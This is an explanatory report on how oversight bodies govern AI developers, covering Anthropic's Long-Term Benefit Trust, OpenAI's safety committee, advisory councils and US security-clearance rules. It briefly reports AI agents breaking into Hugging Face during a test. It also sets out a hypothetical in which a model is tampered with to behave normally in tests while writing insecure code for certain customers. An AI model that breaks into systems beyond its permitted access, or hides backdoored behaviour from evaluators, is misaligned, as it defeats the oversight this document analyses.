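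The founders use the Class F share to elect the other three directors. They can't use it to vote out the directors the Trust elected, so to defeat the trustees outright they would have to change the Trust itself.

From the start, Anthropic allowed for changes to the Trust and its powers in case the experiment failed. Most changes would require agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders make changes without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats on the board. The company gave no percentages in 2023.

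Employees have since become part of this balance. Mowshowitz read the registration statement in detail and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that a special class of employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues. This fits the "limited matters" on which Class E shares vote.

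The Class F share could make it easier for the founders to change the Trust. Suppose, hypothetically, that a change needed 75 percent of all votes and that the Class F share counted in full. The founders would start with 50.1 percent and need another 24.9, about half of the 49.9 percent that everyone else holds. Without the Class F share, supporters of the change would need three-quarters of the other shareholders' votes.

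The case for letting employees decide whether the Trust keeps its powers over their company is that they know the company well, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission, so they might refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust for money. But they also own ordinary shares. According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading. A vote to keep a cautious Trust could now reduce the value of an employee's savings, which she can track through the daily share price.

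The founders' privilege can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450 days begin, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. The process takes at least 540 days, or about 18 months. As long as three founders remain, the share keeps its full weight, and two of the three would normally be enough to direct it. The privilege can also end in other ways, for example if Founder LLC dissolves.

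When the Class F share disappears, the Trust keeps its seats as long as the Class T share is still in place, and Class A shareholders elect the remaining directors. The board also divides into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all its members at once. Trustees would probably have more influence then than ever before. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public-purpose provisions even if someone with no commitment to that purpose acquired the share.

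### A disputed deployment abroad

To see how these powers would work, suppose Anthropic's management wants to install its most capable model in a friendly foreign government's data centre. The contract is worth several billion dollars a year. One trustee, a former intelligence official, believes that the host country's security service will copy the model's weights, and that a hostile state already has informants in that service.

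Management may not have to notify her of the plan. The trustees' right to notice covers actions that could significantly alter the company, and management could reasonably regard even a very large sale as ordinary business, which Anthropic expected the trustees to leave alone. She might learn of the contract from a briefing, a director or a newspaper. She can't delay it, but she can ask management how it would protect the weights and take her concerns to Narasimhan and Liddell. If nobody listens, she can resign and perhaps explain why in public, subject to any confidentiality agreement.

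Her next step is to persuade the other trustees. They vote the single Class T share as a unit, so she can't cast a fifth of it. If they decide by majority, she needs two more votes from a full Trust of five. Her background probably helps her most at this stage. Colleagues who have spent their careers in economics or public health can't independently judge a foreign security service, and may simply trust her. That gives her more influence than one vote in five, but it also means nobody on the Trust is likely to notice if her information is ten years out of date.

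The trustees can then advise the board against the contract. Most real disagreements would probably end here with a compromise, because a chief executive has good reasons to avoid an open conflict with the body that elects most of his board. Management might, for example, send a weaker model or insist on its own hardware and guards.

If management refuses to compromise, the directors have to vote. Suppose the three directors the Trust freely elects want to stop the contract, and the three the shareholders elect want it to go ahead.

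| Seventh director | Votes to stop the contract | Votes to let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trustees | 4 | 3 |
| Sides with management | 3 | 4 |
| Seat is vacant | 3 | 3 |

A three-to-three tie would block the contract if the company's rules require the board to approve one so large, but not if management may sign unless the board forbids it. A trustee who understands procurement might therefore achieve more by getting the board to adopt an approval rule a year before the vote than by arguing about the host country's spies.

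Suppose instead that one of the three directors the Trust can freely elect sides with management. The trustees can remove him and elect someone else, but removing a director over one contract would be a drastic step in a listed company. His replacement would still have to make up her own mind. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance several interests, so she would be on weak legal ground if she voted against the contract merely because the trustees told her to. The threat of removal may be more effective than removal itself, especially with a director who wants another term.

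The trustees can't do the same to the seventh director unless the nominating committee agrees. The Trust can therefore expect three votes against the contract with some confidence, but it has to persuade a fourth director.

The founders have more ways to respond than the trustees. They run the company, so they can rewrite the proposal and resubmit it. They can use the nominating committee to refuse to replace a seventh director who agrees with them. If one of the three shareholder-elected directors changes sides, four founders can use the Class F share to elect someone else at the next opportunity. They can also ask employees to help them change the Trust's powers, although that would take time and attract a lot of attention.

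They could also threaten to leave, and Anthropic's trustees and founders know what happened when OpenAI's employees did so. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back (Fortune, 2026).

Under these terms, a security expert on the Trust probably has the most influence when the trustees choose directors, long before any such dispute. If they elect someone who already knows how foreign intelligence services steal secrets, the trustee who spotted the danger has an ally who can vote on the board.

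### Can the Trust bind the company?

The trustees can't give the company orders. Corporate-law scholars disagree about whether they can bind it indirectly, through the directors, partly because some fear that such bodies have too little power and others that they have too much.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School worries about guardians of a company's mission whom nobody can restrain. His example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that the consumer-goods company Unilever owned for many years, but which had an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories. In response, several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund investments in Unilever. Fried told Fortune that the board's members were hard to remove and "could do whatever they wanted", however much they harmed Unilever.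 He had assumed that nobody would copy the arrangement, until OpenAI gave directors of a non-profit control over its business.

His example is close to the invented case, since a small group with a mission made a foreign-policy decision and the owners bore the consequences. Anthropic's trustees have much less room to do this. They can't cancel a sale, and a large enough majority can change their powers without their consent. These terms protect shareholders from the problem Fried describes, but they also lead sceptics to call the Trust weak. Trustees may be wrong, so it is risky if nobody can overrule them. But if the founders and employees can, the trustees may have to give way when the stakes are highest. Anthropic can't remove either risk completely without making the other worse.

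Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on matters such as AI safety only up to a point, according to Head Topics. He sees more value in the company's status as a public benefit corporation. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to control a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other considerations against the price.

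A director who wanted to turn down the foreign contract could use the same defence. The trustees can elect people who are inclined to refuse a dangerous sale, and the company's legal status allows those people to refuse it, but neither the Trust nor the law forces them to. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society, so a board could defend approving the contract just as easily.

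Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's finances suggest that this could happen very quickly. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Directors who turn down several billion dollars a year would have to find that money elsewhere to meet these commitments.

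Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that stability was a key aim and that "they don't want their company to fall apart". But she said yes when asked whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic. Her view seems right for Anthropic's structure in 2026. Anthropic has made a sudden dismissal of its chief executive less likely by dividing control between trustees, founders and employees, but it has also created more groups that could deadlock.

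After examining OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require an AI safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Anthropic already has such a committee voluntarily. A legal requirement would stop a later board from abolishing it if following its advice would cost the company money, but would not ensure that the members knew anything about AI safety.

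### Who has served on the Trust

Nine people are known to have served as trustees between September 2023 and October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global-health organisation | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | From 2023; still serving after April 2024 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity linked to effective altruism | From 2023; still serving after April 2024 |
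| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of CNAS | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former judge and head of the Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist and member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence | Since October 2026 |

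Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members consider AI a grave danger.

Three of the departures show how hard it is to find people who know this field and have no other ties to it. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to become head of AI safety at a US government institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post that tracked the membership. Cuéllar stayed for about seven months and then took an executive post at Anthropic. His move is the most awkward of the three for the Trust's independence, because a trustee who knows that the company might offer him a senior job has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it, even if he owns no shares.

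Vacancies can also last a long time. After Christiano left, the Trust had only three members for 14 months, until it announced Fontaine. Two trustees could have outvoted the third during that time, and none of the three was a specialist in security or AI.

### Have AI-safety specialists lost their place?

Mowshowitz's complaint that the Trust is not an AI-safety body reflects a change in its membership. Christiano is one of the best-known researchers on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Since he left, the Trust has appointed a foreign-policy specialist, a judge, an economist and an astrophysicist, none of whom made a career in AI safety.

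The first group of trustees was not mainly technical. Christiano was the only AI-safety researcher among the original five. Two ran organisations concerned with health or poverty, and Matheny led RAND, which does much of its work on defence, so the group included security expertise from the start. Anthropic named the same four fields of expertise in 2023 as in its 2026 registration statement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, nevertheless called the trustees a group of experts "in AI and ethics", which would be a strange description of the current members.

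There is a reasonable case for the newer appointments. The trustees' main task is to choose directors and judge how they behave, and people who have led large public institutions have done a lot of that. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions while markets were falling. Someone with a secure reputation outside AI also has less to lose by opposing the company than a young researcher who may want a job there. TheWrap noted in 2023 that at least two trustees had ties to effective altruism, as did Anthropic's leaders, so the newer members may be more independent of the founders' social circle. For a contract like the one in the invented case, Fontaine's knowledge of foreign governments would be more useful than Christiano's knowledge of machine learning.

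The critics' best evidence is the Trust's choice of directors. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell come from entertainment, medicine and government, so the directors who know most about how AI models can fail are probably the company's own executives, above all Dario Amodei, whose decisions the other directors are supposed to check. It would matter much less that the trustees were generalists if they had appointed AI-safety researchers to the board.

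Stubbs may help a little, since an experimental scientist should be quicker than a diplomat to ask whether a test measured the right thing. The trustees could do more by nominating an independent AI-safety researcher for the seventh seat on the board, though they would need the nominating committee's consent. They could also ask Anthropic to pay for specialists who report to the trustees rather than to management.

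## What can such experts do on boards, advisory councils and company staffs?

Anthropic's trustees choose directors and then have to rely on them. Other national-security experts work closer to the decisions, as directors who vote, council members who advise or executives who do the daily work. The table shows how these posts usually differ in an American company.

| | Director | Advisory council member | Executive |
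|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | One on the board and one on each committee she joins | None | None, unless she is also a director |
| Information | Board papers, and a right to inspect company records | Whatever management chooses to share | Whatever her job requires, every day |
| Duty | To the company and its shareholders; in a public benefit corporation, also to its stated purpose | Whatever her contract requires, often just confidentiality | To the company, under the direction of her superiors |
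| Pay | Fees, often with shares | Anything from nothing to fees or shares | Salary, usually with shares |
| Who can remove her | Whoever elects the directors | Management | Her superior or the board |

Companies can change these terms, and OpenAI has changed them more than most. It has agreed with two state governments that its directors will ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

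### How OpenAI's safety committee gained its power

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its nine members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, so six of the nine were reviewing their own employer's safeguards. Paul Nakasone joined in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August (OpenAI, 2024).

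After the review, in September 2024, the board turned the committee into an oversight body of outside directors. Kolter became chair, alongside Nakasone, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman, the board's chair Bret Taylor and the staff experts left the committee, according to TIME. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before each major release. The committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee's four members could stop a release that the other directors wanted.

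The restructuring of October 2025 made the committee's power much clearer. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control in 2019. In 2024 it proposed ending that control. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In the final version, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group.

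Both attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization, on conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) set these out in a signed memorandum, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar ones. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and the Group's managers need the committee's approval for actions that affect safety and security. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee could therefore hold back a model that had passed every cyber test if members knew that a hostile group planned to use the model against power grids.

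Other conditions help keep the committee independent of the business. Its chair cannot be a director of the Group but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. When the Group's directors or the committee's members decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance their company's mission against shareholders' interests. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

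Delaware's attorney general also oversees OpenAI's arrangement, whereas Anthropic has described no such official for its Trust. She represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and she considers "all of humanity" to be the Foundation's beneficiary. She could in principle go to court if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for the sake of profit. But an attorney general would have to learn of the danger first, and the California memorandum provides for meetings with the Foundation's directors only twice a year and with the Group's executives once a quarter.

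### How far the committee's power reaches

The strongest measure in the conditions is halting a release. They don't specify whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test, although it oversees both the development and deployment of models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them.

A board resolution of 15 September 2024 defines more of the committee's authority, but OpenAI had not published it when a former employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups assessed the restructuring in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They called the approval right the most important improvement on the original plan, but doubted that part-time directors could use it effectively in a company with thousands of employees. They asked OpenAI to give the committee full-time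 staff and outside experts. Without that support, the committee depends heavily on briefings from the managers it oversees, though it also has regular contact with the safety and security teams.

Their other main worry was that the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026, and all except Kolter also served on the Group's board. Three of the four committee members OpenAI announced in 2024 therefore help run the business they are supposed to restrain. California requires directors with both roles to take annual training on how the two roles' duties differ, which is a weak remedy if the problem is loyalty to colleagues and to the company's success.

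The rule that directors may consider only the mission stops them from citing a delay's cost to shareholders, but they can still argue that the delay would harm humanity by letting a less careful rival get ahead. The Foundation also has a financial stake. When the restructuring closed, it owned 26 percent of the Group, worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would mean a company worth something like $5 trillion, up from $500 billion. Not For Private Gain warned that this reward could bias the committee towards speed.

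Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did use its power when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but within days he was back and the board had been replaced, as ABC News' *OpenAI appointments former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* recounts. The episode supports Weissman's claim that the control is illusory better than his claim that the nonprofit had never imposed its values. The 2025 agreements give the committee a stronger legal position than the old board had, but they wouldn't stop employees from threatening to leave again.

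The committee has since gained a member who is less likely to approve whatever managers propose. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic. He is a non-voting observer on the Group's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these were personal beliefs, not the output of a model.

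Christiano also has recent government experience testing frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. This gives OpenAI's committee an expert evaluator. He remains an adviser to the center but will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations, so the government loses his help with evaluations.

Christiano's appointment may not meet every condition of the restructuring. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors to be off the Group's board within a year, and Kolter and Christiano make two. But California's memorandum calls for one "current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. When the Foundation announced his appointment, it did not mention any existing director leaving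 the Group's board.

### What Nakasone can do

According to OpenAI's list of directors, Nakasone was still a Foundation director in June 2026, and therefore also a voting director of the Group. He probably still sits on the safety committee. OpenAI named him as a member in September 2024, but neither the list nor the announcement about Christiano gives the committee's full membership.

Nakasone's background would matter if, for example, OpenAI's security staff discovered two weeks before a release that an intruder had spent months in a supplier's network and might have reached the computers that trained the new model. The intruder could have tampered with the model so that it behaves normally in tests but writes insecure code for certain customers. Kolter and Christiano could say how to look for such tampering and how easily a test might miss it. Nakasone could say whether the intruder was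 acting like a criminal looking for something to sell or like an intelligence service willing to wait.

He can't stop the release alone. If the committee now has five members and decides by majority, he needs two other members to vote with him. But if they do, the Group's managers can't overrule the committee on the grounds that the delay is expensive. On an advisory council, he could have given the same warning, but the managers could have gone ahead with the release anyway.

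Shareholders would struggle to punish him for it. They can remove a director of the Group by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47. If those stakes haven't changed and each share carries one vote, opponents of the Foundation would need 66.7 of the other 74 percent, or about nine in ten of those votes, which they couldn't reach without Microsoft. Even if they removed him from the Group's board, he would keep his seats on the Foundation's board and its committee.

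The other directors are a more realistic constraint, and the balance among them is changing. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers to its board, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, as it prepared for a possible stock-market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They know far more about financial risk than about foreign intelligence. They may well defer to Nakasone on questions about spies, but he could find it harder to persuade them to spend heavily on security in the months before a share sale.

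### Anthropic's advisory council

Anthropic has not publicly given its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council any power over decisions. The 11 people it named to the council in August 2025 had held a much wider range of government posts than OpenAI's directors had.

| Member | Government experience | Other work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Republican senator, member of the Intelligence Committee | Consultancy; boards of a hospital group and a cyber company |
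| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury official for terrorism and financial intelligence | Lecturer at Yale Law School |
| Richard Fontaine | State Department, National Security Council and Senate staff | Head of CNAS; trustee of Anthropic |
| Christopher Fonzone | General counsel to the office that oversees the intelligence agencies | None listed |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Head of Wolverine Global |
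| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson | Corporate affairs at VEON |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | None listed |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to the Senate leader Chuck Schumer | Fellow at the Hoover Institution |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA | None listed |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defence | Head of Spirit AeroSystems; boards of Leidos and CAE |
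| Jon Tester | Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee on defence spending | Fellow at the University of Chicago; television analyst |

Anthropic gave the council three tasks: to find useful applications, deepen the company's partnerships with government, and help develop standards for national-security use of AI. It did not mention a vote, a right to see company records, a schedule of meetings or any obligation on managers to respond to the council's advice. Eight of the 11 members had other work, so the role was presumably part-time. Anthropic said it would add members in the following months.

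These experts are well suited to the first task. An engineer may know that Claude can summarise thousands of intercepted messages overnight, while Cohen would know whether a CIA analyst could use the summary. An analyst has to tell her superiors which claims come from a source and which are guesses, and a fluent summary that mixes the two could be worse than no summary. If Cohen pointed this out, Anthropic could change the product before an agency rejected it. A manager would still decide whether the change was worth the engineers' time.

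Setting standards might give the council a more lasting influence. Suppose its members proposed that any model used for intelligence analysis must mark its guesses in this way, and Anthropic adopted the rule. If an agency then wrote it into its contracts, Anthropic's competitors would have to follow it too, and Anthropic would find it hard to drop. The danger is that a company may favour standards it already meets and its rivals don't.

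The council can add less on dangerous weapons than its membership suggests. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby each led the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. But Anthropic was already developing nuclear safeguards with that agency, and Department of Energy experts had tested whether Anthropic's models would reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. Serving officials have access to current secrets and can run tests. The two former heads can play a useful but secondary role by helping the company understand what those officials want.

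Advisers can have more influence if they advise people with power over a decision. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would consult two former officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, to support its new safety committee. Joyce preceded Luber as the NSA's director of cybersecurity. The committee in its present form could halt a release if Joyce warned it about a weakness. Luber advises Anthropic, whose managers are free to ignore his advice. Fontaine is the only member of Anthropic's council with a role beyond advising, because he is also a trustee.

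### Why executives shape more of the daily decisions

In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Business Standard reported that he would manage relations with the US government and with the many countries where Anthropic is expanding. One of his tasks was to find common ground with the Trump administration, although he had worked in President Obama's White House. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, expected him to be "open-minded" towards the administration's positions. Cass is a friend of Cuéllar, so his opinion is weak evidence of how officials would receive Cuéllar.

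The new job gave Cuéllar more influence over what the company does from day to day and less protection if he disagrees with it. For example, a health minister in an allied country might ask whether hospitals can keep using Claude if Washington restricts exports again, and want an answer by that evening. Cuéllar can decide who calls her back, what Anthropic can honestly promise, and whether to ask engineers to prepare a fallback. The trustees might hear about it weeks later, if at all. After 50 such calls, the company has something close to a foreign policy that its directors may never have voted on.

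Executives also influence decisions that formally belong to the board, because they prepare the options directors vote on. If Cuéllar's staff offer the board two ways to enter a country and leave out a third, few directors will know enough to ask for it.

But Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who can presumably dismiss him. As a trustee he could object to her plans and stay in his post, since the other trustees decided whether he kept it. An executive who loses an argument has to carry out the decision or leave. Executives also usually own shares, while the trustees have none. The job itself offers little protection to a critic in Cuéllar's position, so a company that wants honest criticism has to protect it by custom.

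Less senior staff can have great influence over a narrower area. Joel Meyer is Anthropic's Head of Federal Civilian, Public Sector, according to his profile from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. His title suggests that he works with government departments outside defence and intelligence. He previously helped run strategy at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force. Someone with that background would know why an agency that likes a product may still take a year to approve it, and which official can speed up the approval.

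OpenAI's review of military work shows how much such staff can decide. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) explained that its product-policy and national-security teams lead a formal assessment of every use proposed by a national-security customer. They check each proposal against the company's rules, which at the time banned using its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. If they reject a proposal, the company's directors may never see it.

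Those rules need interpretation. OpenAI later agreed to work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems that use AI against hostile drones. Shooting down a drone destroys property but may also save the people it was about to hit. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a one-year, $200 million contract for both "warfighting" and administrative uses. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* reports that a former Pentagon official was by then leading the company's national-security policy team, and describes the company's limits in defence work as unclear. When rules are this open, their meaning depends largely on the people who apply them.

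A former official can also join a company's staff in a purely advisory role. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. He advises the company's leaders, works with allied governments and explains to its teams what security institutions need. OpenAI did not describe him as running a department or having authority to approve or refuse contracts. His influence probably depends on how often Altman and other leaders listen to him, much as it would on an advisory council, though they can consult him every day.

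Driscoll's knowledge is unusually recent. He resigned from the Army post in September, according to Mint's *Who is Dan Driscoll?*, after working on faster procurement and new battlefield technology. His contacts at the Defence Department, the customer he knows best, may be less valuable than his title implies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that he left after months of tension with Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. He may be more useful abroad, since Trump had sent him to talks with Moscow and Kyiv on ending the war in Ukraine.

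### Other technology companies and former British ministers

Larger technology companies have made comparable appointments. Amazon put Keith Alexander, who led the NSA and Cyber Command before Nakasone, on its board in 2020. The two men have similar careers, but Amazon's shareholders elect its directors every year, and no charity with its own mission has a role in choosing them. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in 2025. Like Cuéllar, she moved from an oversight role into management, becoming the company's president and vice chair in January 2026.

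Former British ministers have mostly joined AI companies as advisers or executives. George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with national governments. Two months earlier, Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, had taken part-time advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic. The British committee that reviewed such jobs made it a condition that he not lobby the UK government for either company until two years after he left office. For his first nine months in the posts, he could therefore advise the companies on how governments make decisions but not contact ministers on their behalf.

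## When do governments require security-approved people in a company's governance?

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves chose Paul Nakasone and Richard Fontaine, respectively. The US government gets involved in such choices mainly when a company wants to handle classified information. It then decides which officers need a security clearance, and if foreign investors have enough influence over the company, it also has a say in who sits on the board.

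### Who needs a clearance

The rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company can't apply for clearance by itself. It must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose, and a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it. One of five federal agencies, such as the Defense Department or the Department of Energy, then decides whether the company qualifies. The company may not use its clearance for advertising, so outsiders can't easily tell which AI developers have one.

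The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires three officers to hold clearances at the level of the company's own clearance. The senior management official is accountable for the cleared site and cannot delegate that accountability. This official appoints the facility security officer, who supervises protective measures, and the insider-threat official. In a small company one person may fill more than one of these posts.

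The insider-threat official runs a programme to detect employees who might leak secrets or sabotage classified work. The programme combines information that departments usually keep separate, such as security reports, computer logs and personnel files. Everyone with a clearance receives training before seeing classified material, and again each year, on how foreign services recruit insiders and how to report warning signs. If a stranger at a conference keeps asking a cleared researcher about her government project, the company must report the contact. It must also tell the FBI about possible espionage, but it must not file reports based on rumour.

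These duties resemble the insider-risk measures that Anthropic adopted voluntarily, but they exist to protect government secrets. Information is classified only if the government has determined that it is. The rules therefore don't normally cover the weights of an ordinary commercial model, and an AI company could comply fully while protecting its most valuable model poorly.

Other directors don't always need a clearance. The agency looks at everyone who holds a majority interest or can influence the company's management or its classified work. It may require such a person to get a clearance or let the board exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution stating that the person "can be effectively and formally excluded" from that information and holds no position from which they could harm the classified work. A senior manager who is still waiting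 for a clearance can be excluded temporarily, but the security officer and the insider-threat official cannot.

A company's board can therefore be split between directors who may see classified information and directors who may not. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a special version of a model, and only two of seven directors are cleared to know why. The other five must rely on an unclassified summary and on their colleagues' judgement. A director with a clearance, such as a retired general, would have unusual influence over the board's decision.

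Even a general with a clearance needs a specific reason to know secret information, so hiring him does not by itself give a company access to it. The company must also limit its clearance requests to the people its work requires, and the rules forbid it to build up a "cache of cleared employees" in case they prove useful.

It is less clear whether the rule covers Anthropic's trustees. They elect directors, so an agency might decide that they indirectly influence management and require the company to clear or exclude them. But the rule refers to "officials" of the company, and the trustees could argue that they are not officials.

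### What the government does about foreign owners

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest could use its power over management, whether or not it has done so, to reach classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. The agency begins with a questionnaire, the SF 328, and considers all the circumstances together, including the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, the sensitivity of the information, and whether a foreign government owns any of the company. A Chinese fund's stake could therefore cause much more trouble than the same stake held by a Norwegian fund.

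Influence can also come from a loan, a contract or dependence on foreign customers. In those cases the agency may ask the company to end the loan, find other customers or separate the part of the business that does classified work. When the influence comes from shares, the remedy usually depends on how much say the owner has over the board.

| Remedy | When it normally applies | Who sits on the board | Who approves them | What the foreign owner gives up |
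|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner can't elect a director and has no other right to a seat | The existing directors | No new approval | Access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a seat but doesn't effectively control the company | The owner's representative and at least one cleared outside director | The agency decides whether the outside director qualifies | Unauthorised access to classified information |
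| Special security agreement | The owner effectively owns or controls the company | The owner's representatives, in a minority, and cleared outside directors | The agency decides whether the outside directors qualify | A majority on the board, and unauthorised access |
| Proxy agreement | As above, when the owner must have no part in running the company | The proxy holders, all of whom become directors | The US government | Its votes, except on a few major matters |
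| Voting trust | As for a proxy agreement | The trustees, all of whom become directors | The US government | Its votes and the legal title to its shares |

A special security agreement lets the owner keep some say in running the business, but restricts the information the company can access. For the most sensitive categories, such as top secret information, nuclear-weapons data and certain intelligence, the agency generally has to find that access serves the national interest, and other agencies that control some of this information must agree. Proxy agreements and voting trusts carry no such restriction, because the owner no longer runs the company. An owner that wants its company to compete for the most secret contracts may therefore prefer to give up its voting rights.

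The outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens who live in the country and can hold a security clearance. New appointees must also be "completely disinterested", with no earlier involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. That would probably rule out the former officials with the closest ties to a developer. For example, if Anthropic needed proxy holders, it could hardly choose Fontaine.

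### The government security committee

Under all the remedies except a board resolution, the company must set up a permanent committee of its board, called the government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any company officers on the board who have clearances. They make sure that the company follows the security rules and that violations are promptly investigated and reported.

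The facility security officer is the committee's main adviser and works under its authority. Management selects this officer, but the committee's chair must approve the choice and any replacement, so a chief executive can't alone replace an officer who finds problems. At least once a year the committee meets the agency to review how the arrangement is working, and its chair submits a report that includes any violations, accidental or deliberate.

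The company also needs a plan to keep employees who are not US citizens from seeing information they are not authorized to see. At an AI developer, this could mean separate work areas and badges for researchers who normally share their work with one another. Another plan separates the company's networks from the owner's.

This committee has a firmer link to government than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but a much narrower task. It can insist on an investigation if a classified file goes missing, but it has no duty to consider whether a new public model could help someone make a pathogen.

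### A state fund buys 6, 30 and 60 percent

Suppose a friendly government's investment fund buys shares, each with one vote, in an American AI developer that does top secret work. The regulation sets no percentage at which one remedy replaces another, so the agency has to look at what the fund can do with its shares.

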